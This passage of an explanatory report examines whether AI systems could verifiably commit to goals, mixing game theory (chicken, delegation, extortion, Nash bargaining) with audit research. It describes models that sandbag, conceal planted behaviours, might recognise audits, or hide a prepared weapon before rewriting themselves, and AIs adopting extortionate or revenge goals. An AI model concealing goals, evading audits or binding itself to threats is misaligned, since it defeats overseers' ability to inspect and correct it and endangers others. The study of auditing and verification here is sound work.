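Real audits also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect hidden abilities, rather than hidden goals. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. In the first round, the auditing team classified only one model correctly. It wrongly flagged all three normal models and missed one of the underperforming ones. In the second round, when it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. An audit could therefore fail to clear a country's AI even if the country was hiding nothing.

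More recent work offers a way to make concealment harder. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained a second model to imitate a suspect one and questioned the imitator. They hoped it would learn the hidden behaviour faster than the habit of concealing it. They tested this on 14 AuditBench models that had been trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. Under three sets of instructions that encouraged disclosure to different degrees, the original models confessed in an average of 4, 7 and 22 per cent of answers. The imitators confessed in 16, 40 and 65 per cent, measured at whichever stage of training they confessed most.

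The extra confessions helped an AI auditor that didn't know what to look for. Given three answers to the most direct questioning, it identified at least the topic of the behaviour 78 per cent of the time with the imitators and 38 per cent with the originals. Imitation produced few false confessions. When Prasanna and colleagues repeated the procedure with an innocent model, the imitator falsely confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviours in at most 1.5 per cent of answers, and to the other two in 16.5 per cent.

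The method worked much less well when the imitator and the suspect came from different base models. A rival would therefore want an early version of the suspect model, which the owner may refuse to hand over. Prasanna and colleagues also point out that no existing test model reliably evades audits strategically. Their suspects had learned to keep quiet, but a more capable AI might recognize when it was being audited and change its behavior.

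It is also uncertain how far these results apply to goals that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses similar games to evaluate interpretability tools, leaves open whether success with planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models may be easier to audit because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of the model.

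### Do language models have utility functions?

An auditor who finds that a model favours Russia has found one tendency, which is much less than a utility function. An AI can commit to a utility function only if it has one, or at least behaves as if it did. If a model prefers peace to victory, victory to a draw and a draw to peace, no utility function can describe its choices, because peace would need a higher utility than itself.

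In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. They reported that the choices were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models. If this is right, it makes sense to ask what a language model's utility function is, and a rival might estimate it by asking the model enough of these questions.

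However, a model can give coherent answers without having preferences about the outcomes. For example, it might always pick whichever outcome the question lists first. If researchers ask about every pair in both orders and average the results, each outcome wins half the time, which exactly fits a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. A forced choice can also make a model appear to have a preference when it would have answered "neither" or "it depends" if it could.

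The larger problem for commitment is that a model's answers to a questionnaire don't bind its actions. A model could consistently rank a crash below every other outcome when asked and still dare when its owner has it drive a car. The column player in chicken needs to know what the AI will do when a rival refuses to yield, and an AI trying to win has a reason to answer the questionnaire strategically.

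### Commitment between opaque systems

The idea that AIs could read each other's goals comes from a time when many people expected advanced AI to have an orderly design. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* (Leskelä, 2020) argued that AI systems built with current methods might be as opaque to each other as human brains are. They might be worse than people at judging each other's honesty, since humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to social life, while two AIs from different laboratories may have little in common.

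Leskelä thought this could change over time. Later systems might redesign themselves to be easy to read, because agents that others can trust have more opportunities to trade. But an AI could first arrange something in the outside world, such as an automatic weapon, and then rewrite itself as a sincere peacemaker with no knowledge of it. An inspector who examined every part of the new program would find nothing wrong, but the commitment would still fail the no-bypass test.

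Her survey therefore covers several ways to commit that depend less on mutual transparency. She judged each by whether it could handle many kinds of agreement, whether it would work for many kinds of AI, and whether the agreement would be worth the resources required.

One possible method is a trusted arbitrator. Several AIs that can't understand each other could jointly build a far more capable system, with no goals of its own, to examine each of them and report whether that AI's stated intentions were genuine. The arbitrator would not need to punish anyone. Leskelä doubted that greater capability would be enough, since humans have 86 billion neurons and still can't fully explain the behaviour of a nematode worm with 302. The arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on an AI's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. It would also be expensive, and would have to keep growing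 as the AIs it judged became more capable.

AIs could also rely on a network of partial trust, which would take less effort. Suppose AI A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other for years. A and C can then make agreements through B, although they can't judge each other directly. Longer chains are less reliable. If each link is 90 per cent reliable and the links fail independently, a chain of two links is 81 per cent reliable and a chain of five is 59 per cent reliable.

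An outsider can understand a simple automatic device more easily than a general-purpose AI, because there is no mind to read. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, the forum version of Leskelä's essay, gives the example of Soviet nuclear control systems that sensors alone could apparently trigger. But such devices can't adapt to surprises, and false readings have nearly caused nuclear launches. Leskelä noted that crude mechanisms are better suited to destructive threats than to complicated trade agreements. Most other methods need the cooperation of the party doing the checking, which the target of a threat may refuse to give.

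Strategic delegation means sending an agent with goals other than one's own because others will respond to those goals. For example, a company might appoint a manager whose only task is to keep it in the market, so that competitors don't expect to drive it out. The delegate's goals are no easier to verify than its principal's if both are equally complex. To make verification easier, Leskelä suggests training a delegate for one negotiation and letting the other side watch the training. A proof of training might be useful for this. But someone still has to carry out the agreement afterwards, which probably requires a more general AI.

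Reputation is the most familiar method, but Leskelä thought it would be unreliable when the stakes keep rising. An AI that plans to betray its partners once everything is at stake has good reason to be honest in small matters until then. One reader of the forum version replied that this problem would partly correct itself, because if honesty in small matters were poor evidence of an agent's goals, fewer dishonest agents would bother to imitate it, which would make it better evidence.

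Another reader was more hopeful about opaque systems in general, and suggested that a large neural network's intentions may be easier to check than to disguise. This reader also doubted the comparison with the nematode, because scientists know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are. An inspector who has an AI's weights knows the strength of every connection. In a related proposal, which doesn't require understanding the network, two AIs would exchange copies, and each would test the other's copy in invented situations where it could gain from betrayal.

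The audits give some support to both sides. On AuditBench, better training against confession made hidden behaviours much harder to find and took little effort to apply. But the investigator was a small model with limited time, and Prasanna and colleagues found that concealment often transferred less readily than the behaviour it concealed. The proposal to exchange copies resembles auditors' existing tests of models in simulated scenarios, and it would fail against an AI that could recognise the simulation.

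### What treaty proposals would check

Even a perfect reading of one model's goals would not establish the no-bypass claim, which treaty proposals concentrate on. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States might guarantee that its AI would never help threaten another country's survival, even if an American operator told it to. A rival would have to believe that every powerful American AI it knows about has this property, and that the United States has no other powerful AIs.

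The first belief requires more than a single inspection. Someone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so the rival would need to know that nobody had altered the model since the inspection. Repeated attestation could help, because any change to the weights would change the fingerprint, but it would not reveal a second model in a data centre the rival didn't know about.

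An AI that keeps its promise might still help build a successor that doesn't. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that each system could refuse to work on a successor unless it carried the same guarantee. Such a chain of guarantees would be very hard to achieve, and it would make a mistake in the original goals difficult to correct. The AI might also invent something, such as a new weapon, that people could later use without its help. A guarantee covering such inventions would have to rule out much useful research.

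The second belief, that there are no hidden systems, is easier to test against physical evidence, because training a powerful AI takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Scher and Thiergart examine how states could verify where each other's AI chips are, whether known chips are being used in a large training run, and whether a model evaluation is authentic. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras. They could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that each group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join others to train a large model.

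Another proposal is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work the chip's owner had declared, and a tamper-proof enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone interfered. Scher and Thiergart thought one version might take less than two years to design and test. *Demonstrating Restraint*, written 15 months later, cites an estimate that the technology might still need several years.

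These measures would establish where chips are and what kind of work they do. Scher and Thiergart also make a suggestion that is more directly about goals: states could agree on principles for their AIs to follow, such as refusing to violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more advanced ones. They also discuss a mutually trusted AI that would evaluate both sides' models and report only the result, a version of Leskelä's arbitrator. In the near term, interviews and whistleblower protection may be the most practical way to learn about an AI's goals, since the people who train a model often know what they were trying to make it do.

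In a more modest proposal, *Proving the Negative* (August 2026), Daley imagines a treaty under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. He describes this as a warning system. It tracks the size of training runs, an indicator of what an AI might be able to do that can become outdated. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability, a run just under the limit would produce what used to take a run nearly twice as large.

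Daley also explains that better monitoring might not make agreement easier, partly because inspections that reassure one side can also help it spy on the other. This was part of the reason for a disagreement in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Records of AI chip use might reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. A state that fears this will share less, so its rival will be less certain and ask for more. Inspecting an AI's goals would probably make the problem worse, because the inspector would need access to the weights or to the model's behaviour in sensitive situations.

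A limit on large training runs would also miss many changes to an AI's goals. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a model with 70 billion weights a new hidden behaviour by training a small add-on with 6,000 sample conversations, which is far less work than training the original model. A country could declare every large run, pass every inspection of its chips, and then make its AI unwilling to yield with a run too small for the treaty to cover.

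## Why does a provable change of goals win at chicken?

A government that retrains its AI never to yield removes one of the AI's options. Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that losing an option can help in bargaining, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Outside bargaining, an agent with more options can usually do at least as well as one with fewer. He asked who backs up when two trucks carrying dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver would reverse if he were sure the other wouldn't, and each knows this about the other, so they can go on guessing about each other's guesses without end. If one truck has no reverse gear and the other driver knows it, he stops guessing and backs up.

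Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he hit on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read.

A driver could also lie about his gearbox. Schelling argued for really binding oneself rather than lying, because true claims are usually easier to prove than false ones. The house-buyer's bet, for example, let the buyer make a true claim about his incentives and support it with a document.

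### The steering wheel

The standard illustration is a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver sees that the car can no longer turn, and swerves. *Strategic moves and commitment* treats the throw as the first stage of a new, two-stage game. Chicken has two pure equilibria, but after the throw only one remains, in which the driver without a wheel goes straight and wins.

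People often associate this image with Schelling, but his chapters on bargaining and strategic moves don't use it. Their closest example is a driver who intimidates another driver by going too fast to stop in time.

For the commitment to work, the other player must also be able to prevent the disaster alone. In the 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause*, two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to jump out is the chicken. A driver who locked himself in would die whatever his rival did. Lawrence Freedman pointed out in the New Statesman in 2017 that Bertrand Russell changed the set-up a few years after the film. In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, Russell described two cars driving towards each other along a white line on a long straight road. In this version, one driver's swerve saves both, so a driver who can't swerve has something to gain.

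The best-known early use of the steering wheel example is in *On Escalation* (1965) by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who compared chicken to escalation, which he called a "competition in risk-taking". His skilful player arrives drunk, throws whisky bottles out of the car, wears very dark glasses and finally throws out the steering wheel. Kahn added that this player has a problem if his opponent isn't looking. He presented these as tactics teenagers used, and it is unclear whether he invented the steering wheel tactic or had heard of it.

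Kahn made the underlying argument in 1962, in a passage excerpted in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010). He described a leader who announces that one side has to be reasonable and that it won't be his. Kahn thought such a leader would have a very effective bargaining advantage if he was mad or could convincingly pretend to be, but that a democracy with democratic allies could not use the tactic. In 1965 he used the phrase "rationality of irrationality" for tactics that gain a rational advantage from irrational conduct, or from the expectation of it.

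Madness is much harder to display than a missing steering wheel. Freedman describes how Richard Nixon planned in 1969 to let North Vietnam hear that he was obsessed with communism and couldn't be restrained. American forces raised their nuclear alert level, but Freedman found no evidence that this had much effect on Hanoi's calculations. He saw a dilemma in the strategy, because opponents won't believe a leader who can switch the madness off, but it is dangerous to have a leader who can't.

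An AI's goals are internal, as madness is, but a rival might be able to inspect them. Schelling thought this was rarely possible between people or states. He asked how a prisoner under torture could prove that he didn't know a secret, or how the Soviet Union could show how much it would dislike an all-out war, even if it badly wanted the Americans to know. He made an exception for an artificial game in which each player's values are printed on cards that the player can turn face up. A verifiable utility function would let an AI show its values in a similar way.

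### Changing the payoffs instead of the car

In this game of chicken, A is the row player and B is the column player. A keeps its steering wheel but adopts a new utility function, which subtracts *c* from A's payoff in every outcome where A swerves. B's goals don't change.

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A swerves** | 1 − *c*, 5 | 3 − *c*, 3 |

If B swerves, A already prefers daring, because 5 is more than 3. If B dares, A prefers daring only when −9 is more than 1 − *c*, so *c* must be greater than 10. With *c* = 12, for example, daring gives A −9 rather than −11 if B dares, and 5 rather than −9 if B swerves, so daring is A's dominant action.

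B can work out from the table that A will dare, so it compares −9 for daring with 1 for swerving, and swerves. A gets 5, and since the change of goals subtracted nothing from that outcome, it is also worth 5 by A's old goals. Before the change, A could expect only about 2.67 in the mixed equilibrium. An A that cares only about its old goals therefore has a reason to replace them.

Schelling also described commitments as penalties that a player visibly and irreversibly subtracts from some of its own payoffs. He showed that ordinary game theory can handle them. In one of his examples, a player can bind itself to either of two actions, or to neither, before its rival moves. If we list every plan that each side could follow, the two-by-two game becomes a table of twelve rows and eight columns. The player gets 2 if it stays free and 5 if it binds itself to the better action.

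The size of the penalty matters. Schelling gave another example in which one player needs a penalty of more than 3 to make its threat believable, and the other needs more than 4. If the only penalty available is 3.5, the first player wins because the second can't punish itself severely enough.

A change of goals that is too small may backfire. Suppose *c* is below 10 and the players are in the mixed equilibrium. B then dares with probability (2 + *c*)/12, which makes A indifferent between its actions. A still dares with probability 1/6, because B's payoffs haven't changed. By its old goals, A expects 10/3 − 4(2 + *c*)/12. This is 2.67 when *c* = 0, as before, but only 1.33 when *c* = 4, because B now dares half the time. Real rivals may not randomise so precisely, and the two pure equilibria also survive when *c* is below 10, but the calculation gives A no reason to expect that a small change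 of goals will make B dare less often.

A could also change its goals to mind the crash less, rather than to take pride in daring. Adding more than 10 to its utility for that one outcome has the same effect. Schelling observed that other drivers keep away from taxis because they know taxi drivers don't care about dents. He also suggested, not quite seriously, that the first driver to be fully and visibly insured should win every dispute over right of way. The other driver can't respond by buying the same policy, because no company would insure him once the first driver has no reason to avoid an accident.

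An AI with the new utility function can still steer round a fallen tree, unlike a driver without a wheel, because it has lost only its willingness to give way to B. The change of goals is therefore more precise than removing the wheel, but its effects may also last longer. If A later meets a car whose steering has failed, it will drive straight into that car with *c* = 12, whereas its old utility function would have made it swerve and get a payoff of 1.

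### How convincing does the proof have to be?

B will rarely be certain that A has changed its goals. Let *m* be the probability B assigns to A having the new goals, and suppose that A would swerve if it still had its old ones. Then *m* is also the probability B assigns to A daring, and B should swerve if *m* is above 1/6, even if B thinks A probably hasn't changed.

An unmodified A can predict this. If it expects B to swerve, it gets 5 by daring and 3 by swerving, so it dares too. B therefore only needs to assign a probability above 1/6 to A's goals having changed. Every kind of A then dares, and B is right to swerve even if A's goals haven't changed. If that probability, *m*, is below 1/6, the evidence doesn't settle the outcome, because B may still dare and expect an unmodified A to swerve.

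The worse a crash would be, the less evidence B needs before it should swerve. If a crash is worth −97 to each player instead of −9, A would need a larger change of goals, with *c* above 98, but B should swerve once the probability *m* that A has made this change is above 1/50. Nuclear-armed states might therefore respond to evidence that a company in a contract dispute would ignore.

A's evidence may not convince B. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and assume that B dares if it doesn't. When B dares, A crashes if it has really changed its goals, but if it has only imitated the change, it can see that the bluff has failed and swerve at the last moment.

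| | B is convinced | B is not convinced | Expected utility | Beats 2.67 if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A really changes its goals** | 5 | −9 | 14*q* − 9 | 5/6 |
| **A imitates the change** | 5 | 1 | 1 + 4*q* | 5/12 |

If faking a change of goals convinces B as often as really changing them, A does better by faking at every value of *q* below 1. But then B should ignore the evidence, because an A that had changed nothing would produce it too. A real change is worth making only if A's proof of it is more convincing than a fake would be. If real proof convinces B 95 per cent of the time and a fake does so 20 per cent of the time, A's expected payoff is 4.3 from the real change and 1.8 from the fake.

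The quality of verification affects threats as much as treaties. Schelling remarked that a person can show that he has a loaded gun but can't prove it by saying so, and that he can't show the signature on a cheque over the telephone. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* similarly defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to make others' model of its future behaviour match its own. That definition covers a refusal to swerve as well as a promise of peace.

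### Managers who want something other than profit

A rewrote its own goals, but a principal can get the same result by sending a delegate whose goals are different from the start. Schelling showed this with a small game in which Column moves first and Row second. If Row makes its own decision, Column can steer the game to an outcome worth 5 to Column and 1 to Row. If Row instead hands the decision to a third party who prefers the top row whatever Column does, Column does best by choosing the outcome that gives Row 5 and Column 3. Even if Row has to pay the third party's reward of 2 out of its own gains, it keeps 3, which is better than 1.

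Economists have worked out this idea for companies. *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (Vickers, 1985) and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) show that owners who want profit should often hire managers who don't want only profit, provided that competitors can see what the managers want.

Suppose two firms, A and B, make the same product, and the margin (the price minus the cost of making one unit) is $30 minus the total number of units they make. If A makes *q* units and B makes *r*, A's profit is *q*(30 − *q* − *r*). For a given *r*, A's profit is highest when *q* = (30 − *r*)/2. Similarly, B's best output for a given *q* is *r* = (30 − *q*)/2. Both conditions hold when each firm makes 10 units. The margin is then $10, and each firm earns $100.

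A's owners now publicly promise their manager a bonus of $7.50 for each unit sold. They can offset the full cost of the bonus by lowering the manager's salary. The manager acts as though the margin were $7.50 higher and makes (37.5 − *r*)/2 units. B still follows its old rule. As a result, A makes 15 units and B makes 7.5. The margin falls to $7.50, and A earns $112.50 while B earns $56.25.

This is exactly what A would earn if it could commit to its output before B chose. A's manager has a goal that A's owners don't share, which leads the manager to flood the market. Each extra unit then becomes less profitable for B, so B produces less, like the driver who swerves, and A's owners gain.

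B's owners can hire the same kind of manager. When both sets of owners choose their bonuses to maximise their own profit, each pays $6 a unit. Each firm makes 12 units, the margin falls to $6, and each earns $72 instead of $100. Neither wants to stop alone, because if A dropped its bonus while B kept paying $6, A would make 8 units to B's 14 and earn $64.

| | A's output | B's output | A's profit | B's profit |
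|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither pays a bonus** | 10 | 10 | $100 | $100 |
| **Only A pays a bonus** | 15 | 7.5 | $112.50 | $56.25 |
| **Both pay a bonus** | 12 | 12 | $72 | $72 |

Fershtman and Judd found that delegation makes competition less fierce instead of fiercer when firms with slightly different products compete by setting prices. Suppose firms A and B each sell 24 − 2 × their own price + their rival's price, and have no costs. Without delegation, both charge $8 and earn $128. If A's owners visibly reward their manager for keeping the price up, A charges about $8.57, and B responds by raising its own price to $8.14. A then earns $128.57, and B, which didn't delegate, earns $132.60. If both delegate, each earns about $133.30.

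Owners' choice between aggressive and restrained delegates depends on how a rival will respond. In the output game, as in chicken, a rival backs off from an aggressive opponent, so owners want aggressive delegates. In the pricing game, a rival responds to restraint with restraint, so owners want restrained delegates, and both firms gain while their customers pay more. Whether visible goals lead to peace or conflict between AIs would likewise depend on the situation they are in.

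A rival that dislikes a delegate's goals may try to bypass the delegate. Schelling saw this weakness in the house-buyer's bet. The seller could offer the third party who holds the bet a small sum to release the buyer. The third party would be wise to accept, because he collects nothing if the buyer gets the house for $16,000. Schelling's remedy was to bet with so many people that the seller couldn't afford to negotiate with them all. The owner of an AI that will not yield is in a similar position to that third party. If the owner can retrain the AI and B can reach the owner, B will argue with the owner instead of the AI.

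### When rivals see the goals dimly or not at all

A's bonus worked because B knew about it. If B doesn't know about the bonus and keeps making 10 units, A's manager still responds to the $7.50 bonus by making 13.75 units. The margin falls to $6.25, and A earns $85.94, less than the $100 it would have earned without a bonus.

*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) examines secret contracts of this kind more generally. In the simplest case, hiring an agent under a contract that nobody else can see doesn't change the possible outcomes. Katz found exceptions in which known frictions between a principal and its agent, such as the agent's dislike of risk, let a rival infer something about the contract.

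Showing B a contract also achieves nothing if A can secretly rewrite it. Once B has cut its output to 7.5, A's most profitable output is 11.25 units, which would earn it $126.56 instead of $112.50, so A's owners would like to show B the bonus and then cancel most of it. B can predict this, so it needs evidence about the contract in force when production begins.

*Commitment and Observability in Games* (Bagwell, 1995) showed that if neither firm randomises, the first mover loses its whole advantage when its rival sees its choice with even a slight chance of error. Suppose A chooses its output first, and B gets a reading of it that is occasionally wrong. If B is certain in equilibrium that A makes 15 units, B treats any other reading as a mistake and makes 7.5 units regardless. But A then does better to make 11.25 units, so this is not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out everything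 except 10 units each, even if the reading is wrong only once in a million times.

Later work made this result look less damaging. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that there is also an equilibrium with a little randomising, whose outcome gets close to the leader's outcome as errors become rare. B is then unsure what A has done, so it has a reason to use the reading. Maggi (1999) found that commitment can also regain its value if the leader has private information, such as its costs, because B again can't predict the leader's choice without the reading.

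Noise does less harm to A in chicken, where A can still win but is no longer guaranteed to. The outcome in which A dares and B swerves is an equilibrium of the original game, so Bagwell's argument does not rule it out. The same is true of the opposite outcome. If B is certain that A has not changed its goals, B can dismiss any contrary audit as a false alarm and dare. If A foresees this, it will leave its goals alone and swerve.

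B's certainty is a strong assumption when the rival is an AI. Training sometimes produces goals that nobody intended, and a developer may have reasons to plant others. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A's AI will never yield, and an audit reports such a goal 58 per cent of the time when it exists and 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't. A positive report raises B's estimate to 0.058/0.103, or about 56 per cent, far above the 1/6 threshold at which B should swerve. The best tool in the AuditBench experiments had a 58 per cent success rate, so present-day audits might be good enough to support a threat if their false alarm rate were as low as 5 per cent.

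In chicken, A also has no reason to change its goals back once B has decided to swerve, because daring is then A's best move under either its new goals or its old ones. A would want its old goals back only if B refused to swerve. But in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that has proved it will cooperate gains by secretly changing back, because defecting against a cooperator gives it a better outcome, so its partner has to guard against a reversal until the last moment. A promise to cooperate therefore needs more durable proof than a refusal to swerve.

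### Visible emotions and inherited preferences

People can't rewrite their goals at will, but they may have inherited some that work in the same way. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?*, Frank (1987) argues that he would, if other people could tell he had one. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating is a good partner in a prisoner's dilemma, and signs of guilt such as blushing are hard to fake. Honest people who recognise one another can cooperate and earn more than cheats who are left to deal with each other.

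In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Frank explained why the cheats don't die out. Checking a partner takes effort. Suppose this effort lowers the payoff by 0.5, and honest people who check always find an honest partner. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, they get 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. An honest person who trusts everyone gets 3 times the share of honest people in the population, so checking is worthwhile only while that share is below 5/6. Below 5/6, cheats can find only other cheats and get 1, so honesty spreads. Above it, people stop checking, and a cheat who meets an honest partner gets 5. The population therefore settles at about five honest people in six. If checking lowered the payoff by only 0.1, about 97 per cent would be honest.

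Economists have studied the same process with preferences of every kind. In their models, people act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine how many successors they have. *What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) showed that in almost every game, some distortion of a player's preferences benefits that player through its effect on others. Selection therefore usually doesn't produce people who want exactly what helps them multiply. In the example of the two firms, a visible bonus of just $1 a unit for A's manager raises A's profit from $100 to $103.11, so selection for profit would favour managers who don't maximise it. Heifetz and colleagues found that distorted preferences can survive even if others observe them imperfectly.

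In chicken, the advantage of having a goal of always daring depends heavily on whether other players can see that goal. Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs. Most have the ordinary payoffs, but a few have goals that make them always dare. If everyone can recognise these darers, an ordinary player who meets one swerves, so the darer gets 5 and the ordinary player gets 1. Two ordinary players get 2.67 each on average, and two darers crash and get −9 each. When a share *h* of the population are darers, a darer expects 5 − 14*h* and an ordinary player expects *h* + 2.67(1 − *h*). The darers multiply until these are equal, at *h* = 7/37, or about 19 per cent. Everyone then expects 2.35, less than the 2.67 they expected when there were no darers.

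Players whose goals make them dare gain nothing from those goals if nobody can recognise them. Ordinary players notice only that people dare more often, so they dare less often themselves until the overall frequency of daring returns to 1/6. Everyone's expected payoff is then 2.67, whatever their goals.

The mixture with 19 per cent darers may not last either. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allowed any preferences to appear and found that when players can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give everyone a higher average payoff. In chicken, the efficient outcome is for everyone to swerve and get 3. Newcomers can spread in a population getting 2.35 if they swerve with each other and otherwise behave like the existing players, because they do better with each other and no worse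 with anyone else.

Players whose goals make them want to match their opponent's action could keep a population's payoff at 3. They swerve when they meet each other, but they dare against a visible darer, so the darer gets −9. An ordinary player who meets one expects only 2.67, because it can neither exploit the matching player nor trust it to swerve.

When preferences are invisible, Dekel and colleagues found that a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. For this population, that means daring with probability 1/6 and getting an average payoff of 2.67. Proof of goals can therefore raise everyone's payoff in the long run, although it helps the darers first. But these models assume many encounters in a large population, where crashes gradually eliminate the goals that cause them. That process may not help two states with one powerful AI each, because they may not have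 a second encounter.

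## How does proof of goals become a means of extortion?

An AI that refuses to swerve in chicken is using a road it wanted to use anyway, while an extortionist's AI threatens a harm it would have no reason to cause if the target had nothing to give. Both tactics depend on proof of what the AI will do, but extortion can leave the target worse off than if it had never met the extortionist.

### How extortion differs from chicken

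Suppose A can do $40 of damage to B's property, at a cost to itself of $10. A demands $15 not to do it. A decides whether to bind itself to the threat in a way that B can check, and B decides whether to pay if threatened. The table shows what each gains or loses in dollars, with A's result first.

| | B refuses | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| **A binds itself to the threat** | −10, −40 | 15, −15 |
| **A leaves B alone** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

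As in chicken, A and B both do worst when neither gives way. A does best to threaten if B will pay, and to leave B alone if B will refuse. Once A has bound itself to carry out the threat, B loses less by paying. The game therefore has two pure equilibria. In one, A threatens and B pays. In the other, A makes no threat because B would refuse. Jesse Clifton describes a threat game with the same two equilibria in a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, written for the Effective Altruism Foundation. Clifton warns that the players may act on different equilibria, so that A threatens, B refuses and A carries out the threat.

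In chicken, A gets something it values by driving straight if the road is clear, whereas in the extortion game, damaging B's property costs A $10 whatever B does, so A would never do it for its own sake. A driver in chicken may also win the payoff of 5, but B can do no better in the extortion game than the zero it would have had if A didn't exist.

Some cases are hard to classify. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, ask how blackmail differs from a barista's refusal to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the range of abilities a person has.) The barista isn't an extortionist by the definition used here, because a café would withhold coffee from people who can't pay even if it weren't making a threat. The classification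 is harder when an act would earn A $1 and cost B $100, and A demands $90 not to do it. A would go ahead even if B had no money, so A didn't invent the harm to extract a payment. But A would also be better off accepting $2 than going ahead, so if it insists on $90, it is using the same stubbornness that wins at chicken.

### Why a costly threat needs commitment

If A has not bound itself to carry out its threat, B can predict that A will walk away if B refuses, because causing the damage would cost A $10. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if every player would still want to follow its plan at each point the game could reach. A's threat fails this test, and the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda concludes that rational agents who meet only once would never carry out such threats.

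The agenda then gives three reasons why real threats might still be credible. First, an agent that meets others repeatedly can build a reputation by carrying out its threats. Second, people often punish others even when it leaves them worse off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the second player either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The second player typically rejects unfair offers, even though a small share is better than none. An AI might pick up the same habit if people help make its decisions, or if its training with other agents gives it humanlike instincts. Third, an agent can commit itself to carrying out a threat.

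Miller and colleagues doubt that reputation would work well for an AI that can rewrite itself. After publicly breaking a promise, such an AI could add a large penalty for breaking promises to its utility function and show the change to future partners. Since it could repair its reputation this way, it has less reason to protect that reputation, and others have less reason to rely on it. They would want to see the AI's goals instead. An AI that could prove its honesty but chose not to would also look suspicious.

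As in chicken, the proof doesn't have to be perfect. B loses $15 if it pays and $40 if it refuses and A carries out the threat, so B should pay if the chance that A would carry it out is above 37.5 per cent (15/40). If the damage would cost B $15 million, B should pay $15 even if that chance is only slightly above one in a million. Miller and colleagues discuss an extreme version called Pascal's mugging, in which the threatened harm is so vast that a probability of one in a trillion might be enough to make an AI give in.

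### Holding out for eighty dollars

In an example from Miller and colleagues, two agents have to divide $100, and neither gets anything if they can't agree. One agent has changed its utility function so that it would lose an enormous amount of utility by accepting less than $80. If the other agent has ordinary goals, it will probably take the $20, because the alternative is nothing. But if both agents have made the same change, they need $160 between them and both get nothing.

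As in chicken, the first agent adopts a new goal because it expects the change to serve its old one. An AI can do this only if it is intelligent enough to recognise the opportunity. For this reason, Miller and colleagues dispute a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal.

Agent A, which holds out for $80, can take most of what it and agent B could gain together, but no more, because B can always refuse the deal and be no worse off than before. If A can also damage B's property, refusing no longer protects B.

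### Changing what happens if talks fail

What B will concede depends on its disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. The Nash bargaining solution makes this dependence exact. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) defines the solution as the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over their disagreement point. Unlike the simple merged utility function, it doesn't favour whichever player uses larger numbers, because doubling all of A's utilities doubles every product and leaves the best outcome unchanged.

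Suppose A and B are dividing $100, each player's utility equals the dollars they receive, and both get 0 if talks fail. When A gets *x* dollars, the product of their gains is *x*(100 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 50.

Now A commits to causing the damage if talks fail, which changes the disagreement payoffs to −10 for A and −40 for B. The product is (*x* + 10)(140 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 65. A gets $65 and B gets $35, although A never causes any damage. In general, A's share is $50 plus half the difference between B's loss and A's loss if the threat is carried out. A gains nothing from the threat if these losses are equal, and its share falls below $50 if its own loss is larger.

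In 1953, John Nash considered threats of this kind between players who could bind themselves to carry them out. Without a binding commitment, the disagreement point (what each player gets if they fail to agree) stays at zero, and the players split the money equally.

An AI could bind itself to a threat by changing its goals. Miller and colleagues quote the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that an AI might add a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and reveal it to an opponent. This goal could take at least two forms. The AI could lose 11 units of utility if it fails to punish a refusal, or gain 11 if it punishes one. Either change makes punishing better for the AI than backing down, but the two lead to different bargains.

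| A's goals | A's utility if talks fail | B's utility if talks fail | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Money only, so the threat is empty** | 0 | 0 | $50 | $50 |
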